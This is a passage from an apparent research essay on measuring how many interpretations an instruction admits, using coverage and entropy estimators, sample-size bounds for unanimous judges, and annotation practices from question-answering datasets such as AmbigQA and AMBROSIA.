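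How finely interpretations are divided affects some measures more than others. Suppose that three of the five people who wrote "most complaints" meant complaints and two meant customers who complained. Separating them raises the count from 4 to 5, the exponential of the entropy from 3.2 to 4.5 and the inverse of the summed squares from 2.8 to 4.2. Merging the two interpretations held by one person each instead lowers the original values to 3, 2.8 and 2.6. Effective numbers are therefore less sensitive than the plain count to arbitrary decisions about rare interpretations, but more sensitive to whether a common one is divided.

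### Interpretations that nobody mentioned

The ten people may not have mentioned every interpretation that others would find plausible, so counting only theirs will usually give too low a number. How far too low depends on the share of people who would give each interpretation. Ecologists face the same issue, called the unseen-species problem, when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they caught.

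Gotelli and colleagues describe two woodlands with 20 tree species each. In one, every species makes up 5 percent of the trees. In the other, one species makes up 81 percent and the remaining 19 make up 1 percent each. Two samples of 20 trees from the even woodland contained 15 and 13 species, while two from the uneven woodland contained 3 and 4. Someone who compared these counts would conclude that the even woodland has several times as many species as the uneven one.

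Rare interpretations provide most of the information about what is missing. If several interpretations came up only once, they came up largely by luck, and there are probably others that did not. Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this idea into an estimate of coverage during their wartime codebreaking. *Confidence Intervals for the Coverage of Low Coverage Samples* (Esty, 1982) defines coverage as the sum of the probabilities of the observed classes. The Good-Turing estimate is 1 − *n*<sub>1</sub>/*n*, where *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of interpretations that exactly one person mentioned. In the complaints task there are two of these, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, and an eleventh person would have about a 20 percent chance of mentioning a new interpretation.

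We can check this reasoning by leaving out one person at a time. Only two of the ten people, those who wrote "quickest to fix" and "most damaging to revenue", hold an interpretation that nobody else shares. So two times out of ten, the person left out would have added a new interpretation to the other nine. Strictly speaking, this estimates what a sample of nine would miss. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) reports that the resulting bias for the full sample is at most 1/*n*, which is 10 percentage points here.

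Chance is a bigger problem than this bias. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which applies the method to what language models know but have not yet expressed, warns that the estimate has extremely high variance. In the complaints task, one person's answer can change it a lot. If the person who wrote "most damaging to revenue" had written "quickest to fix" instead, the split would be 5, 3 and 2, and the estimated coverage would be 100 percent. If one of the three who wrote "most severe" had given a fifth interpretation, the estimate would be 70 percent.

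### From coverage to a total

Dividing the observed count by the coverage estimates the total number of interpretations, which here is 4 / 0.8 = 5. This treats coverage, which is a share of probability, as a share of the interpretations. The two are the same only if all interpretations are about equally common, and Cecconi and colleagues note that statisticians devised the estimator for that case. The missing 20 percent of probability could belong to one interpretation that a fifth of people hold or to twenty that 1 percent hold each.

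In the uneven woodland, the estimated total can be far too low even when the estimated coverage is accurate. Suppose a sample of 20 trees contains 17 of the dominant species and one each of three others. The estimated coverage is 1 − 3/20, or 85 percent, close to the true coverage of 84 percent. The estimated total is 4 / 0.85, or about 4.7 species, but the woodland has 20.

A correction by the statisticians Chao and Lee, which Cecconi and colleagues describe, allows for unequal shares. It multiplies the first estimate of 5 by the 13/45 chance that a pair of people agrees, which gives 1.44. Five equally common interpretations would have given 1, so the excess of 0.44 indicates how uneven the shares are. The correction multiplies this excess by *n* times the missing share divided by the coverage, or 10 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 2.5, and adds the result to the first estimate, giving 6.1. Cecconi and colleagues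 consider the method too sensitive to errors in the first estimate, which can easily be wrong in a sample of ten. With the splits above in which one person changed their answer, the first estimate would have been 3 or 7.1.

Gotelli and colleagues recommend estimating a reliable minimum when the data are too sparse for a reliable total. Their formula for this minimum, Chao1, uses only the number of types observed and how many of them were seen exactly once or exactly twice. When no type was seen exactly twice, as in the complaints task, it adds *n*<sub>1</sub>(*n*<sub>1</sub> − 1)/2 to the observed count, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. It is therefore safer to call 5 an estimated minimum than the task's total number of interpretations.

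Even a researcher who only needs to compare tasks needs comparable samples. If five people interpreted one task and ten interpreted another, the second has had more chances to collect rare interpretations. Dividing each count by the number of people does not solve this, because the count grows more slowly as people are added. Ecologists use a method called rarefaction, which calculates how many types a smaller sample would have contained on average. Five people picked at random from the ten would have mentioned 2.9 interpretations on average, so 2.9 is the number to compare with the count from the five-person task. Gotelli and colleagues suggest that such comparisons need samples of at least 20 to 50, which is more than most annotation studies collect for one item. Roswell and colleagues prefer to compare samples with equal coverage, since a task with many interpretations needs more people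 than a task with few before its sample is equally complete.

### How far a small sample underestimates entropy

Missing interpretations also make the entropy estimate too low, because all the probability is divided among the interpretations in the sample. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured this error for language models. They asked each model the same question many times, grouped the answers that had the same meaning, and calculated the entropy of the groups, known as semantic entropy. Since the true entropy is unknown, they used the value from 100 answers as the reference and tested how closely an estimate from 10 answers matched it.

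For the model Gemma-2 9B, the usual entropy estimate had a mean squared error of 0.46 on HotpotQA, a collection of questions with one correct answer each, and the correction reduced it to 0.30. On BioASQ, whose biomedical questions have up to 15 reference answers, the correction reduced the error from 1.64 to 0.78. If the entropies are in nats, the uncorrected BioASQ error corresponds to a typical gap of about 1.3 nats, which would make an effective number wrong by a factor of 3.6. After correction, the factor would still be about 2.4. The uncorrected error was larger on BioASQ than on HotpotQA for all five models in the study, so small samples seem to give the least accurate estimates where answers vary most.

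The correction builds on a method by Chao and Shen that can be applied by hand. That method first multiplies each share by the estimated coverage. In the complaints task, the shares become 0.4, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.08, leaving 0.2 for interpretations that nobody mentioned. The method then divides each interpretation's contribution to the entropy by the chance that at least one of ten people would mention it. This chance is nearly 1 for an interpretation with a share of 0.4 but only 0.57 for one with a share of 0.08, so rare interpretations count for more, to make up for the missing ones. The entropy rises from 1.17 to 1.45 nats, and the effective number of interpretations rises from 3.2 to 4.3.

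McCabe and colleagues replaced the coverage in this calculation with the observed number of categories divided by an estimated total. For the total, they used the higher of the Good-Turing figure and an estimate based on how similar the answers are to one another. Because they define coverage as the share of categories observed, their method also assumes equal frequencies. The correction can also overestimate entropy. On three questions in another dataset, one model gave only two kinds of answer in 100 attempts, but the rare kind appeared among the first ten, and the corrected entropy was about ten times the reference.

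These results come from small models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, because the researchers lacked the computing power to run larger ones. The figures also describe how much models' answers vary, and people's interpretations of an instruction may be distributed quite differently. The error should be in the same direction in these other cases, since it follows from the mathematics of sampling, but its size may differ. Mistakes in grouping can also cause the opposite error. If a coder puts two wordings of the same interpretation into separate groups, the entropy comes out too high.

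Newer estimators improve on these methods without removing the problem. McCabe and Huang start with a guess at the missing probability, calculate how much probability a sample of that size would be expected to miss if the guess were right, and adjust the guess until the two agree. For the complaints task, this gives about 12 percent instead of 20, assuming there is one unseen interpretation. In simulations with ten samples, their estimator had the lowest average error whenever there were more categories than samples. They also note that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general, and that estimators with little bias tend to vary more from one sample to the next. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026), which combines coverage with a measure of similarity between answers, finds that its gains come mostly at the smallest sample sizes.

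### When everyone agrees

None of these corrections helps when all ten people give the same interpretation, even though an eleventh person might give a different one. The count is 1, the entropy is 0, both effective numbers are 1, and the estimated coverage is 100 percent because no interpretation came up only once.

A researcher can calculate the chance that a sample of judges misses an interpretation. Let *ε* be the share of potential judges who hold that interpretation. The chance that none of *k* independently picked judges holds it is (1 − *ε*)<sup>*k*</sup>. To keep this chance at or below *δ*, the researcher needs *k* to be at least log(*δ*) / log(1 − *ε*). Richter and Papadakis use this bound to decide how many programs a model must write before they conclude that it follows only one interpretation.

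Ruling out other interpretations with a combined share above 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence, requires setting *ε* to 0.01 and *δ* to 0.05. The formula gives 298.1, so the study needs 299 people, and all of them have to agree. The confidence level means that if more than 1 percent of potential judges held another interpretation, everyone would agree in less than 5 percent of samples this size. The table uses the formula in reverse to show how large a share other interpretations could have and still go undetected when everyone in a sample agrees.

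| People who all agree | Share that may hold another interpretation (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63 percent |
| 5 | 45 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 20 | 14 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent |

Few studies can collect as many responses as the lower rows require. Asking 299 people about each of 100 tasks would take almost 30,000 responses. The study of essay descriptions by Holter and colleagues collected about 12 responses per description. Even if all 12 had matched, as many as 22 percent of people could have held another interpretation. Agreement among three annotators doesn't rule out that most people would disagree with them.

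These are upper limits, and the true share is often much smaller. But they matter for an experiment that treats agreement among annotators as proof that a task is clear. If 26 percent of potential judges hold another interpretation, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one of two judges holds it.

The bound also assumes that the people are drawn independently from the population that will supply the judges. If ten warehouse workers all take "first" to mean the most complaints, that is little evidence of what a product-safety specialist would think, and asking 289 more warehouse workers would not help. With a limited budget, it is probably better to ask a few people from each relevant group than many from one.

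Researchers can learn more about a set of tasks than about any one task in it. Suppose five people interpret each of 60 tasks, and 45 of the 300 responses give an interpretation that nobody else gave for the same task. By the Good-Turing estimate, one more person would give a new interpretation about 15 percent of the time, averaged across the tasks. This figure is much steadier than the estimate for a single task because it draws on 300 responses, but it doesn't show which tasks would receive the new interpretations.

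## Asking several people what an instruction means

The split of 5, 3, 1 and 1 in the complaints task came from asking ten people to write down what they thought "first" meant. A different question would have produced different numbers. The table compares four ways of asking.

| Design | Question about the complaints task | What the answers measure | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating | "How would you decide which problem goes first?" | The share of people who hold each interpretation | Each person reveals only one interpretation |
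| Listing | "What could 'first' mean? Write down everything you can think of." | The range of interpretations people can imagine | People include far-fetched ones |
| Rating | "How plausible is it that 'first' means most severe?" | How widely people would accept each interpretation | The list omits some interpretations |
| Predicting | "What would most people take 'first' to mean?" | What people believe about others | Those beliefs may be wrong |

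Asking people to restate the instruction comes closest to what an oversight experiment needs, because a judge also usually has one interpretation in mind. But someone who writes "most complaints" might still accept severity as a fair meaning of "first" after seeing a report that puts the charger first. Restatements can therefore exaggerate how often verdicts will differ. Some restatements also remain ambiguous. "Say which problem to tackle first" fits all four meanings, so it helps to ask how the person would carry out the task.

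Asking people to list interpretations requires fewer participants because each can contribute several. Annotators of question-answering datasets such as AmbigQA work in a similar way. Listing also encourages ingenious interpretations. ArgonDigital's *The art and science of disambiguation* illustrates this with "Mary had a little lamb", an exercise by Donald Gause and Gerald Weinberg, who wrote about software requirements. The line could mean that Mary owned a lamb, gave birth to one, ate some or conned a mild-mannered person. Lists also don't show how common an interpretation is. All ten people might list "most severe" even if only three would act on it.

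### Polls of software requirements

Software engineers have long had a practical reason to measure differences in interpretation, since a developer who misunderstands a requirement builds the wrong system. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) point out that customers and developers can disagree about a requirement without realizing it. Asking them whether they understand the requirement would not reveal the disagreement.

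Gause and Weinberg's ambiguity poll asks for a number instead. Weinberg posted the chapter that describes it as *Measuring Requirements Ambiguity* (2014). The procedure has three steps:

1. Give everyone the same statement and have them work on it independently.
2. Ask each person to estimate one quantity for their solution, such as its cost.
3. Divide the largest estimate by the smallest.

About a thousand people spent one minute each on the instruction "Design a transportation device". Their estimates of the manufacturing cost ranged from $10 to $1.5 billion. The chapter gives the ratio as 1.5 billion to 1, but the correct ratio is 150 million to 1. In a more realistic case, 14 qualified people estimated the cost of an automated system for handling catalogue requests. Their estimates ranged from $15,000 to $3 million, a ratio of 200 to 1. The company's president halted the feasibility study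 until someone wrote a clearer requirement.

For the complaints task, a researcher could give people the complaint log and ask how many complaints their chosen fix would address. The four meanings of "first" lead to 400, 6, 90 and 25, so the ratio of the largest answer to the smallest is about 67. Nobody has to group any text to calculate this. But the ratio would also be 67 if people held only the two interpretations that lead to 400 and 6. It can't fall as more people answer, so ratios from a poll of 14 people and a poll of a thousand aren't comparable. Cost estimates are also noisy, because two engineers with the same system in mind may price it differently. Asking for a quantity that people can look up avoids most of that noise.

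The poll also counts freedom in the form of the solution as ambiguity. In an extract from Gause and Weinberg's book released by its publisher, Dorset House, an igloo, a castle and a space station all answer one request for protection from the elements. If the client would accept any of the three, the request has one interpretation and many solutions, but the costs of those solutions would differ enormously.

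Davis, Overmyer and colleagues (1993), in *Identifying and Measuring Quality in a Software Requirements Specification*, proposed a measure that compares interpretations directly. Several reviewers interpret every requirement in a document, and the score is

*Q* = *n*<sub>ui</sub> / *n*<sub>r</sub>

where *n*<sub>r</sub> is the number of requirements and *n*<sub>ui</sub> is the number for which all reviewers gave identical interpretations. If a study has 20 tasks and the reviewers agree completely on 13, the score is 0.65.

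This score describes a set of tasks, and it treats a task on which one reviewer in ten disagrees the same as one that splits the reviewers in half. It also depends on the number of reviewers. Suppose that 90 percent of people interpret each task one way and 10 percent another. Two reviewers would agree on 82 percent of the tasks on average, all of five reviewers on 59 percent, and all of ten on 35 percent. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of reviewers. Davis and colleagues remark later in the paper that nobody can measure ambiguity adequately.

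They also proposed a score for understandability, the share of requirements that all reviewers thought they understood. The complaints instruction would probably score well on understandability but badly on ambiguity, because each reviewer would feel sure of a different meaning.

Both the poll and the share of identical interpretations count any difference between people as ambiguity. In *Ambiguity in Law*, the legal writer Bryan Garner argues that disagreement alone doesn't make a legal text ambiguous. By the usual legal definition, the text must have more than one reasonable interpretation. If a reviewer overlooks the words "last quarter" and summarises the whole year, the reviewers' interpretations differ even though the instruction was clear. To exclude such mistakes, somebody has to judge whether each interpretation is plausible.

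### Rating supplied clarifications

*SemEval-2022 Task 7* (Roth, Anthonio and Sauer, 2022) describes a large-scale collection of plausibility judgements for a competition between language-processing systems. The researchers used how-to guides from the website wikiHow in which an editor had clarified a sentence by inserting a word or phrase. In an example from their pilot study, an editor changed "Call and ask questions", in a guide to choosing a hair salon, to "Call the salon and ask questions". Language models generated alternatives to "the salon", such as "the owner" and "your stylist".

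In the main study, each sentence came with the editor's insertion and four generated alternatives that the researchers selected to differ in meaning. Crowd workers rated how much sense each clarification made in the guide, from 1 to 5. Two people rated each clarification in the training data, and four rated each one in the data for testing systems. Clarifications that averaged 4 or more counted as plausible, those that averaged 2.5 or less as implausible, and the rest as neutral.

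The sentences in the test data had 1.84 plausible clarifications on average. This average doesn't estimate how many interpretations a sentence admits, because the list of clarifications stopped at five. Some plausible clarifications may also be compatible with each other, and Roth and colleagues leave identifying the ones that conflict to future work.

In the pilot study, the annotator preferred the editor's insertion in 68 percent of cases, found a generated clarification equally good in 24 percent and preferred the generated one in 8 percent. A supplied list with only the editor's version would therefore have omitted an alternative at least as good in about a third of cases.

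Averaging the ratings causes a different problem. Two raters who both give a 3 produce a neutral label, and so do two who give a 2 and a 5, although only the second pair disagree. Suppose that product-safety staff rate "most severe" at 5 and warehouse staff rate it at 1. With equal numbers of each, the average is 3, so "most severe" would not count as plausible, even though the judges would disagree about it. Reporting the share of raters who give an interpretation at least 4 would show this split. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they combined different people's judgements and that future work should consider individual differences.

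Individual ratings matched the label based on the average 79.4 percent of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because each person's rating is part of the average. The best system in the competition matched 68.9 percent of the labels. It correctly predicted whether a sentence had at least two plausible clarifications 75.2 percent of the time.

### How the wording of the question changes the answer

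Research on statutes suggests that asking people whether an instruction is ambiguous is risky when they care about the outcome. In *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010) distinguish between whether one person is uncertain about a text and whether people as a group would disagree about it, which can happen even if every member is certain.

Their survey of nearly 1,000 law students found that the distinction matters. When asked for their own opinion, students with strong policy preferences about a case were much less likely to call the statute ambiguous. When asked whether an ordinary reader would find it ambiguous, their answers no longer followed their preferences in the same way. Similarly, someone determined to get the charger fixed may sincerely say that "first" has only one meaning.

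In a follow-up study, *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011) measured how preferences affect what people think a statute means. They surveyed more than 1,500 law students about disputes from the US Supreme Court. Students said which side they wanted to win as a matter of policy. They were also told to set that preference aside and choose between the two sides' interpretations. Some students were asked which interpretation better fitted the ordinary meaning of the text, others which one the drafters had intended, and others which one ordinary readers of English would think fitted better.

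One case depended on whether a seller of pornographic videos had to know that a performer was under 18. Among students who strongly wanted the government to win, 85 percent thought the government's interpretation better fitted the ordinary meaning, compared with 11 percent of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. The gap almost disappeared when students predicted what ordinary readers would think, with 37 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second choosing the government's interpretation.

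The same pattern appears, though less strongly, when the researchers combine the cases. Answers were on a four-point scale from the defendant's interpretation to the government's. The regression implies that students with the strongest opposing preferences differed by about 1.6 points when they judged the ordinary meaning themselves. The difference was about 1.4 points when they judged the drafters' intent and 0.6 when they judged how ordinary readers would interpret the text.

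Asking people what the manager meant by "first" may therefore give little protection against their own preferences. Asking them to predict other people's interpretations doesn't always help either. When the students predicted which interpretation a court would adopt, their answers again followed their preferences. Farnsworth and colleagues speculate that people project their own good sense onto a legislator or a judge, whereas thinking about ordinary readers makes them focus on the words' conventional meaning. This possibility is a reason to be careful about asking participants to guess how an expert will interpret a task.

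Researchers who want to forecast disagreement between judges should ask people how they interpret the text themselves, rather than how ordinary readers would. In the video case, two students picked at random, one from each opposing group, would choose the same interpretation about 23 percent of the time when judging the text themselves, but about 53 percent of the time when predicting ordinary readers. If these students were going to judge outputs according to their own interpretations, 23 percent would be the relevant figure. An estimate of future verdicts should include the influence of preferences, even though that influence is an error in an estimate of what the words allow.

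### Inferring interpretations from behaviour

People can also show how they interpret an instruction by carrying out the task. In the AmbiBench experiments by Tamkin and colleagues, participants labelled sentences with letters. If a sentence mentioned an animal but no outdoor location, the letter a participant chose showed which of the two features they were following, unless they were guessing.

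The researchers took care not to suggest an interpretation. Participants typed their answer into a text box instead of selecting it from a list, and each participant saw only one set of examples, so nobody could learn from earlier sets. But a single answer doesn't show whether a participant was following an interpretation or guessing. If half the participants follow the animal and half follow the location, they will score 50 percent on average, the same as if everyone had picked a letter at random.

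In another experiment, people saw up to twenty examples and were told the correct answer after each one. By the end, the intended feature was almost certainly clear. The participants still did worse than the best language model, which did worse than an ideal learner. Some wrong answers must therefore have had causes other than remaining ambiguity, such as inattention or difficulty with the task.

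The experiments also tested only two candidate features per sentence, so they could not have found a third interpretation. That made sense for a controlled test of how people and models resolve ambiguity. With a real request, the researcher doesn't know the candidates in advance and needs to find them by asking people to restate the request or list its possible meanings.

### Whom to ask, and how many

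Experts don't always find fewer interpretations than lay people. Davis and colleagues give the example of a requirement to "generate a dial tone". People outside telephony may find it ambiguous because they don't know that standards specify the frequency. Engineers who work on domestic systems know the standard and may see only one meaning. Engineers who work on both domestic and international systems know that the standards conflict, so they find it ambiguous too.

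Legal researchers have surveyed both ordinary and expert readers. *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2022) tested rules for interpreting statutes by asking 4,500 people in the United States and a sample of law students to evaluate hypothetical scenarios. *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025) measured how far the two kinds of reader agree. Whose understanding should count is contested in law, but the question is easier to answer for an oversight experiment, which needs the interpretations of the people who will take part and of whoever provides the reference verdict.

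A study needs separate results for these groups as well as a combined one. If all the lay participants take "first" to mean most complaints and all the safety experts take it to mean most severe, the task will look perfectly clear within each group, but *s*, the probability that a lay participant and an expert share an interpretation, will be zero.

How a study selects people within a group can also affect its results. After collecting their training data, Roth and colleagues lengthened their qualification test from four questions to six. The share of clarifications labelled implausible was 27 percent in the training data but 39 and 34 percent in the two later sets. Roth and colleagues attribute the increase to the longer test, although the number of raters per clarification also rose from two to four.

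The most direct approach is to ask the people who will later judge the outputs, but this can change how they judge. Someone who has just rated four meanings of "first" will probably notice an ambiguity they would otherwise miss. A researcher can avoid this by asking other people from the same population. Nobody else can stand in for the expert who provides the reference verdict, but the expert can write down one interpretation before seeing any outputs or any list of alternatives.

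The number of people needed depends on how the study will use their answers. If half of a sample shares the expert's interpretation, the 95 percent margin of error on that share is about 31 percentage points with 10 people, 20 with 25 and 10 with 100. Ten people may be enough to show that a task is seriously ambiguous, but not to rank it against a task with a similar split. Finding rare interpretations may take many more people, as the calculations for unanimous samples showed.

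With a limited budget, it makes sense to collect restatements first and then have a second group rate the interpretations in them. The restatements show what share of people arrive at each interpretation, and the ratings help separate unusual but reasonable interpretations from misreadings. The restatements come first because people who have seen a list of interpretations might choose one they would never have thought of.

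### Grouping free-text answers

To count the interpretations, someone must first decide which restatements express the same one. At least two coders should do this independently, using the same written rule about how finely to divide interpretations and without knowing who wrote each answer. They also need a category for answers that merely repeat the instruction, such as "deal with the top priority", because they might otherwise put these in whichever group is already largest.

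Simple percentage agreement makes coders look more consistent than they are. Suppose one coder divides ten restatements into groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and another splits the group of five into 3 and 2 because some people would count customers instead of complaints. Both coders put 7 of the 45 pairs together and keep 32 apart, so they agree on 39 pairs, or 87 percent.

Much of this agreement would occur by chance, because most pairs belong apart under either grouping. The adjusted Rand index corrects for it. The coders put 13 and 7 pairs together, so random groupings of the same sizes would have 13 × 7 / 45 = 2.0 of these pairs in common on average. The index compares the actual overlap of 7 with this figure and with the mean of 13 and 7, which is 10:

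(7 − 2.0) / (10 − 2.0) = 0.62

Identical groupings would score 1. The one disputed split also changes the estimate of *s* from 29 percent under the first coder's grouping to 16 percent under the second's. Even if the coders settle their differences by discussion, the study should report the result under each original grouping, because discussion doesn't make the boundary less arbitrary.

The people who wrote the restatements can also help check how the coders grouped them. Each person reads sample reports, like those proposed earlier for comparing interpretations, and says which would satisfy the instruction as they understood it. If two people in the same group accept different reports, either the coders merged two interpretations or one of the restatements was too vague to classify. People must write their restatements before they see the reports, because the reports expose them to other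 interpretations.

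## How question-answering datasets annotate ambiguity

Question-answering researchers ask annotators to list the possible answers to a question and rewrite the question to fit each answer. Names and dates are easy to compare, so researchers can use the answers to tell whether two rewrites express different interpretations, which avoids much of the work of grouping restatements. *AMBIGQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) used this format for 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, and several later datasets reuse or correct its annotations.

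### How annotators built AmbigQA

For the questions reserved for developing and testing models, the procedure had three steps:

1. Two workers independently search English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to the question.
2. A worker who finds several answers writes a version of the question for each one. The worker changes as few words as possible, and each version must have only that answer.
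3. A validator, who sees both workers' lists and the pages they opened, accepts or rejects each list or combines the valid entries into a new one.

The researchers skipped the third step for the 37 percent of questions on which the workers' answers matched exactly.

One question is when the first Harry Potter film came out. The film premiered at the Odeon Leicester Square in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in British and American cinemas on 16 November. One rewrite of the question adds "at the Odeon Leicester Square" and the other adds "in cinemas". Few people would notice this ambiguity without looking up the film, and Min and colleagues found that many others were noticeable only after such research. Annotators of the complaints task would similarly need to see the complaint log, since someone with only the instruction may not realise that a few large customers account for much of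 the revenue.

Min and colleagues sorted 100 of the development questions by what made them ambiguous, and some belonged to several types. The last column of the table shows a similar gap in the complaints task.

| What is unclear | Share | Example from AmbigQA | Similar gap in the complaints task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39 percent | When two characters in *Grey's Anatomy* marry, informally or legally | Complaints received or complaints resolved last quarter |
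| Which property | 27 percent | The number of episodes in a season, with or without a bonus episode | The number of complaints, with or without repeats from one customer |
| Which entity | 23 percent | The career record of Clay Matthews Jr. or Clay Matthews III | Complaints to the online shop or to the repair service |
| Which type of answer | 16 percent | The group that performs a song or its lead singer | The faulty product or the process that caused the fault |
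| Which time | 13 percent | The release date of "the new" season of *Family Guy* | The last calendar quarter or the last financial quarter |
| Several questions in one | 3 percent | The British prime minister and the viceroy during the Quit India movement | The summary and the recommendation |

### How complete the lists are

The two workers often produced different lists. Min and colleagues measured agreement with the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared answers divided by the combined length of the two lists. If one worker lists two answers and the other lists only one of them, the score is 2 × 1 / 3, or 67 percent. The average on the development questions was 60.8 percent. Some mismatches were probably harmless, since validators accepted both lists for a further 39 percent of questions. For the remaining 24 percent, one worker had missed a valid answer or included an invalid one.

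The score gives a rough estimate of the share of answers that workers find. If both lists have the same length, a score of 60.8 means that each contains about 61 percent of the other's answers. If the workers also search independently and every answer is equally easy to find, one worker finds about 61 percent of all the answers, and two workers together find 1 − 0.39<sup>2</sup>, or 85 percent. The true shares may be lower because both workers will tend to miss the same obscure answers. They may also be higher, because harmless mismatches in wording lower the score.

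Agreement was much higher when there was already a list of answers to check. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 validated questions, and their answers scored 89.0 against the validators'. People seem to agree more readily on whether a proposed answer is valid than on which answers exist. But if the researchers started from the same lists as the validators, both groups could have missed an answer that the two workers had left out, and the score would not have dropped.

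An earlier dataset's answers to the same questions also provide a partial check on omissions. AmbigQA lacked the earlier answer for 29.4 percent of the development questions. Min and colleagues examined 50 of these cases and judged their own annotations correct in 92 percent of them. In most cases, the two datasets only worded the answer differently or the earlier answer was wrong. Workers therefore seem to find the most obvious interpretation reliably, but this check provides little evidence about whether they find rare ones.

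One worker annotated each training question, and no one validated the annotations. Of these questions, 47 percent had several answers, compared with about 50 percent of the development questions and 56 percent of the test questions. Min and colleagues think the training figure is lower because a single worker finds slightly fewer answers. The test set is a poor comparison because it contains more hard questions. The earlier dataset kept a question only if an annotator had found a short answer to it, and test questions had five annotators while the others had one. A question that half of annotators could answer therefore had a 97 percent chance of entering the test set, compared with 50 percent for the development set.

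The share of questions counted as ambiguous also depends on the rule for combining lists. When validators accepted more than one list for a question, Min and colleagues used the shorter one in their statistics. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports that 58.5 percent of the same development questions are ambiguous, apparently because it counts any question with several answers in at least one list. For 8.5 percent of the questions, one accepted list had a single answer and another had several, so the choice of rule changes the result by more than the gap between the training and development questions.

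The average number of interpretations per ambiguous question also varies. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* reports 3.17 for development questions, while *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports about 4.3 for its 575 AmbigQA questions. The two analyses may have used different questions or combined the lists of interpretations differently. A count is hard to interpret unless the study also reports how many people searched for interpretations and how it merged their lists.

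### Where the lists stop

For *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) wanted annotators to write a paragraph covering every interpretation of an ambiguous question. They started with the 7,207 AmbigQA questions that at least one annotator had marked as ambiguous. Each had between 2 and 46 interpretations. They dropped the 417 questions with more than six because a coherent paragraph could not cover that many interpretations. They later excluded another 474 because the new annotators doubted whether the listed interpretations were valid, although some of those doubts may have been mistaken. This left 6,316 questions.

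Saparina and Lapata justify their similar limit of five by suggesting that asking the user to clarify may work better than a longer list. AmbigQA's instructions limited workers to the three most recent events when a question's answer depended on the date. A question about "the new" season of *Family Guy* has three interpretations because of this limit, though the programme had been running for well over three seasons.

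Dropping questions with long lists distorts counts by removing the most ambiguous items, which makes the remaining ones look more typical than they are. Shortening the lists keeps those items but makes a question with twenty interpretations look the same as one with three. For a study of open-ended tasks, it is better to keep such items and record "more than six". The four meanings of "first" would fit within the limits of five and six, but also distinguishing how to calculate each measure would give eight, which exceeds both limits.

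AmbigQA let workers skip a question if it was "too subjective or too ambiguous". This makes sense for a dataset of factual questions, but it is the AmbigQA rule that transfers worst to a study of oversight, because it would remove many of the tasks the study is about.

### Errors that later researchers corrected

AmbigQA-HQ consists of 100 questions that Tang and colleagues checked by hand, 96 from AmbigQA and four new ones. The table shows how some of the errors affected the count, including errors in questions that the researchers rejected. The last column gives a similar mistake in annotating the complaints task.

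| Error | Example | Count before and after | Similar mistake in the complaints task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rewrites divide a two-part request | When and where the Winter Olympics began | 2 → 1 | One rewrite asks only for the summary, another only for the recommendation |
| The rewrites narrow the question | Who has the most likes on Instagram, in 2015, 2016 or 2017 | 3 → 1 | "Say what to fix first in the warehouse" |
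| A rewrite still has several answers | Which women appear in a ZZ Top video, with three listed together | 2 → 4 | "Say which problem is most important" |
| The question does not support a rewrite | When a television series started, with the dates of three later episodes | 5 → 2 | "Say which complaint arrived first" |
| Several rewrites have the same answer | Who wrote, produced or first recorded a song | 6 → 2 | "Most complaints" and "most frequent" as separate entries |

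The corrections raised some counts and lowered others, so adding or subtracting a constant wouldn't fix the original counts. AmbigQA-HQ doesn't show how common each error is, because it was built from questions judged clearly ambiguous.

In a larger review, *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used a different rule. They assigned two answers to the same interpretation if one response could include both without making either wrong, irrelevant or misleading. Several filming locations for one film therefore share an interpretation. The mountain peak and the country where the oldest bristlecone pine stands also share one, because they describe the same place at different levels of detail.

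Lee and colleagues sampled 2,000 AmbigQA questions and excluded 321 whose answers change over time. They relabelled 206 of the remaining 1,679 from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 from unambiguous to ambiguous. Their final labels imply that about 605 of the 1,679 were originally labelled ambiguous, so they removed that label from about a third of the questions that had it.

Much of this difference comes from definitions rather than mistakes. Lee and colleagues treated a band and its singer as two aspects of one answer to the question of who sings a song, whereas Min and colleagues counted them as different types of answer. Min and colleagues also counted two-part questions as a source of ambiguity, but Tang and colleagues rejected them. Two researchers on Lee's team independently labelled 150 questions and agreed on 88 percent, but 50 of the questions were incomplete or otherwise defective,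 such as "what is the", and were probably easy to label.

A rewrite must also remove the ambiguity it targets. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) revises a collection of questions about long documents, changing 106 of its 1,082 annotations. In 38 cases it changes the question, sometimes to state which interpretation applies. For example, a company's "total debt" may or may not include its leases, so the corrected question names the balance sheet lines to use. It warns that adding a word like "all" only replaces one ambiguity with another. In the complaints task, "fix the most important problem first" would have the same flaw, because "important" is also open to interpretation. "Fix the problem with the most complaints first" would avoid it, because the manager can look up which problem that is.

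### Running queries and testing what follows

Database questions allow a stricter check than comparing written answers, because each interpretation can be run as a query. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) contains 1,277 ambiguous questions that people might ask a database. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" can mean a separate list for every gym or only the activities that all the gyms have in common. The researchers had a language model generate databases in which the interpretations give different results, such as one where all the gyms offer yoga but their other classes differ. They reviewed the databases by hand, and annotators wrote the questions and a rewrite for each interpretation. The researchers also ran the queries to confirm that every interpretation returned a result and that the results differed.

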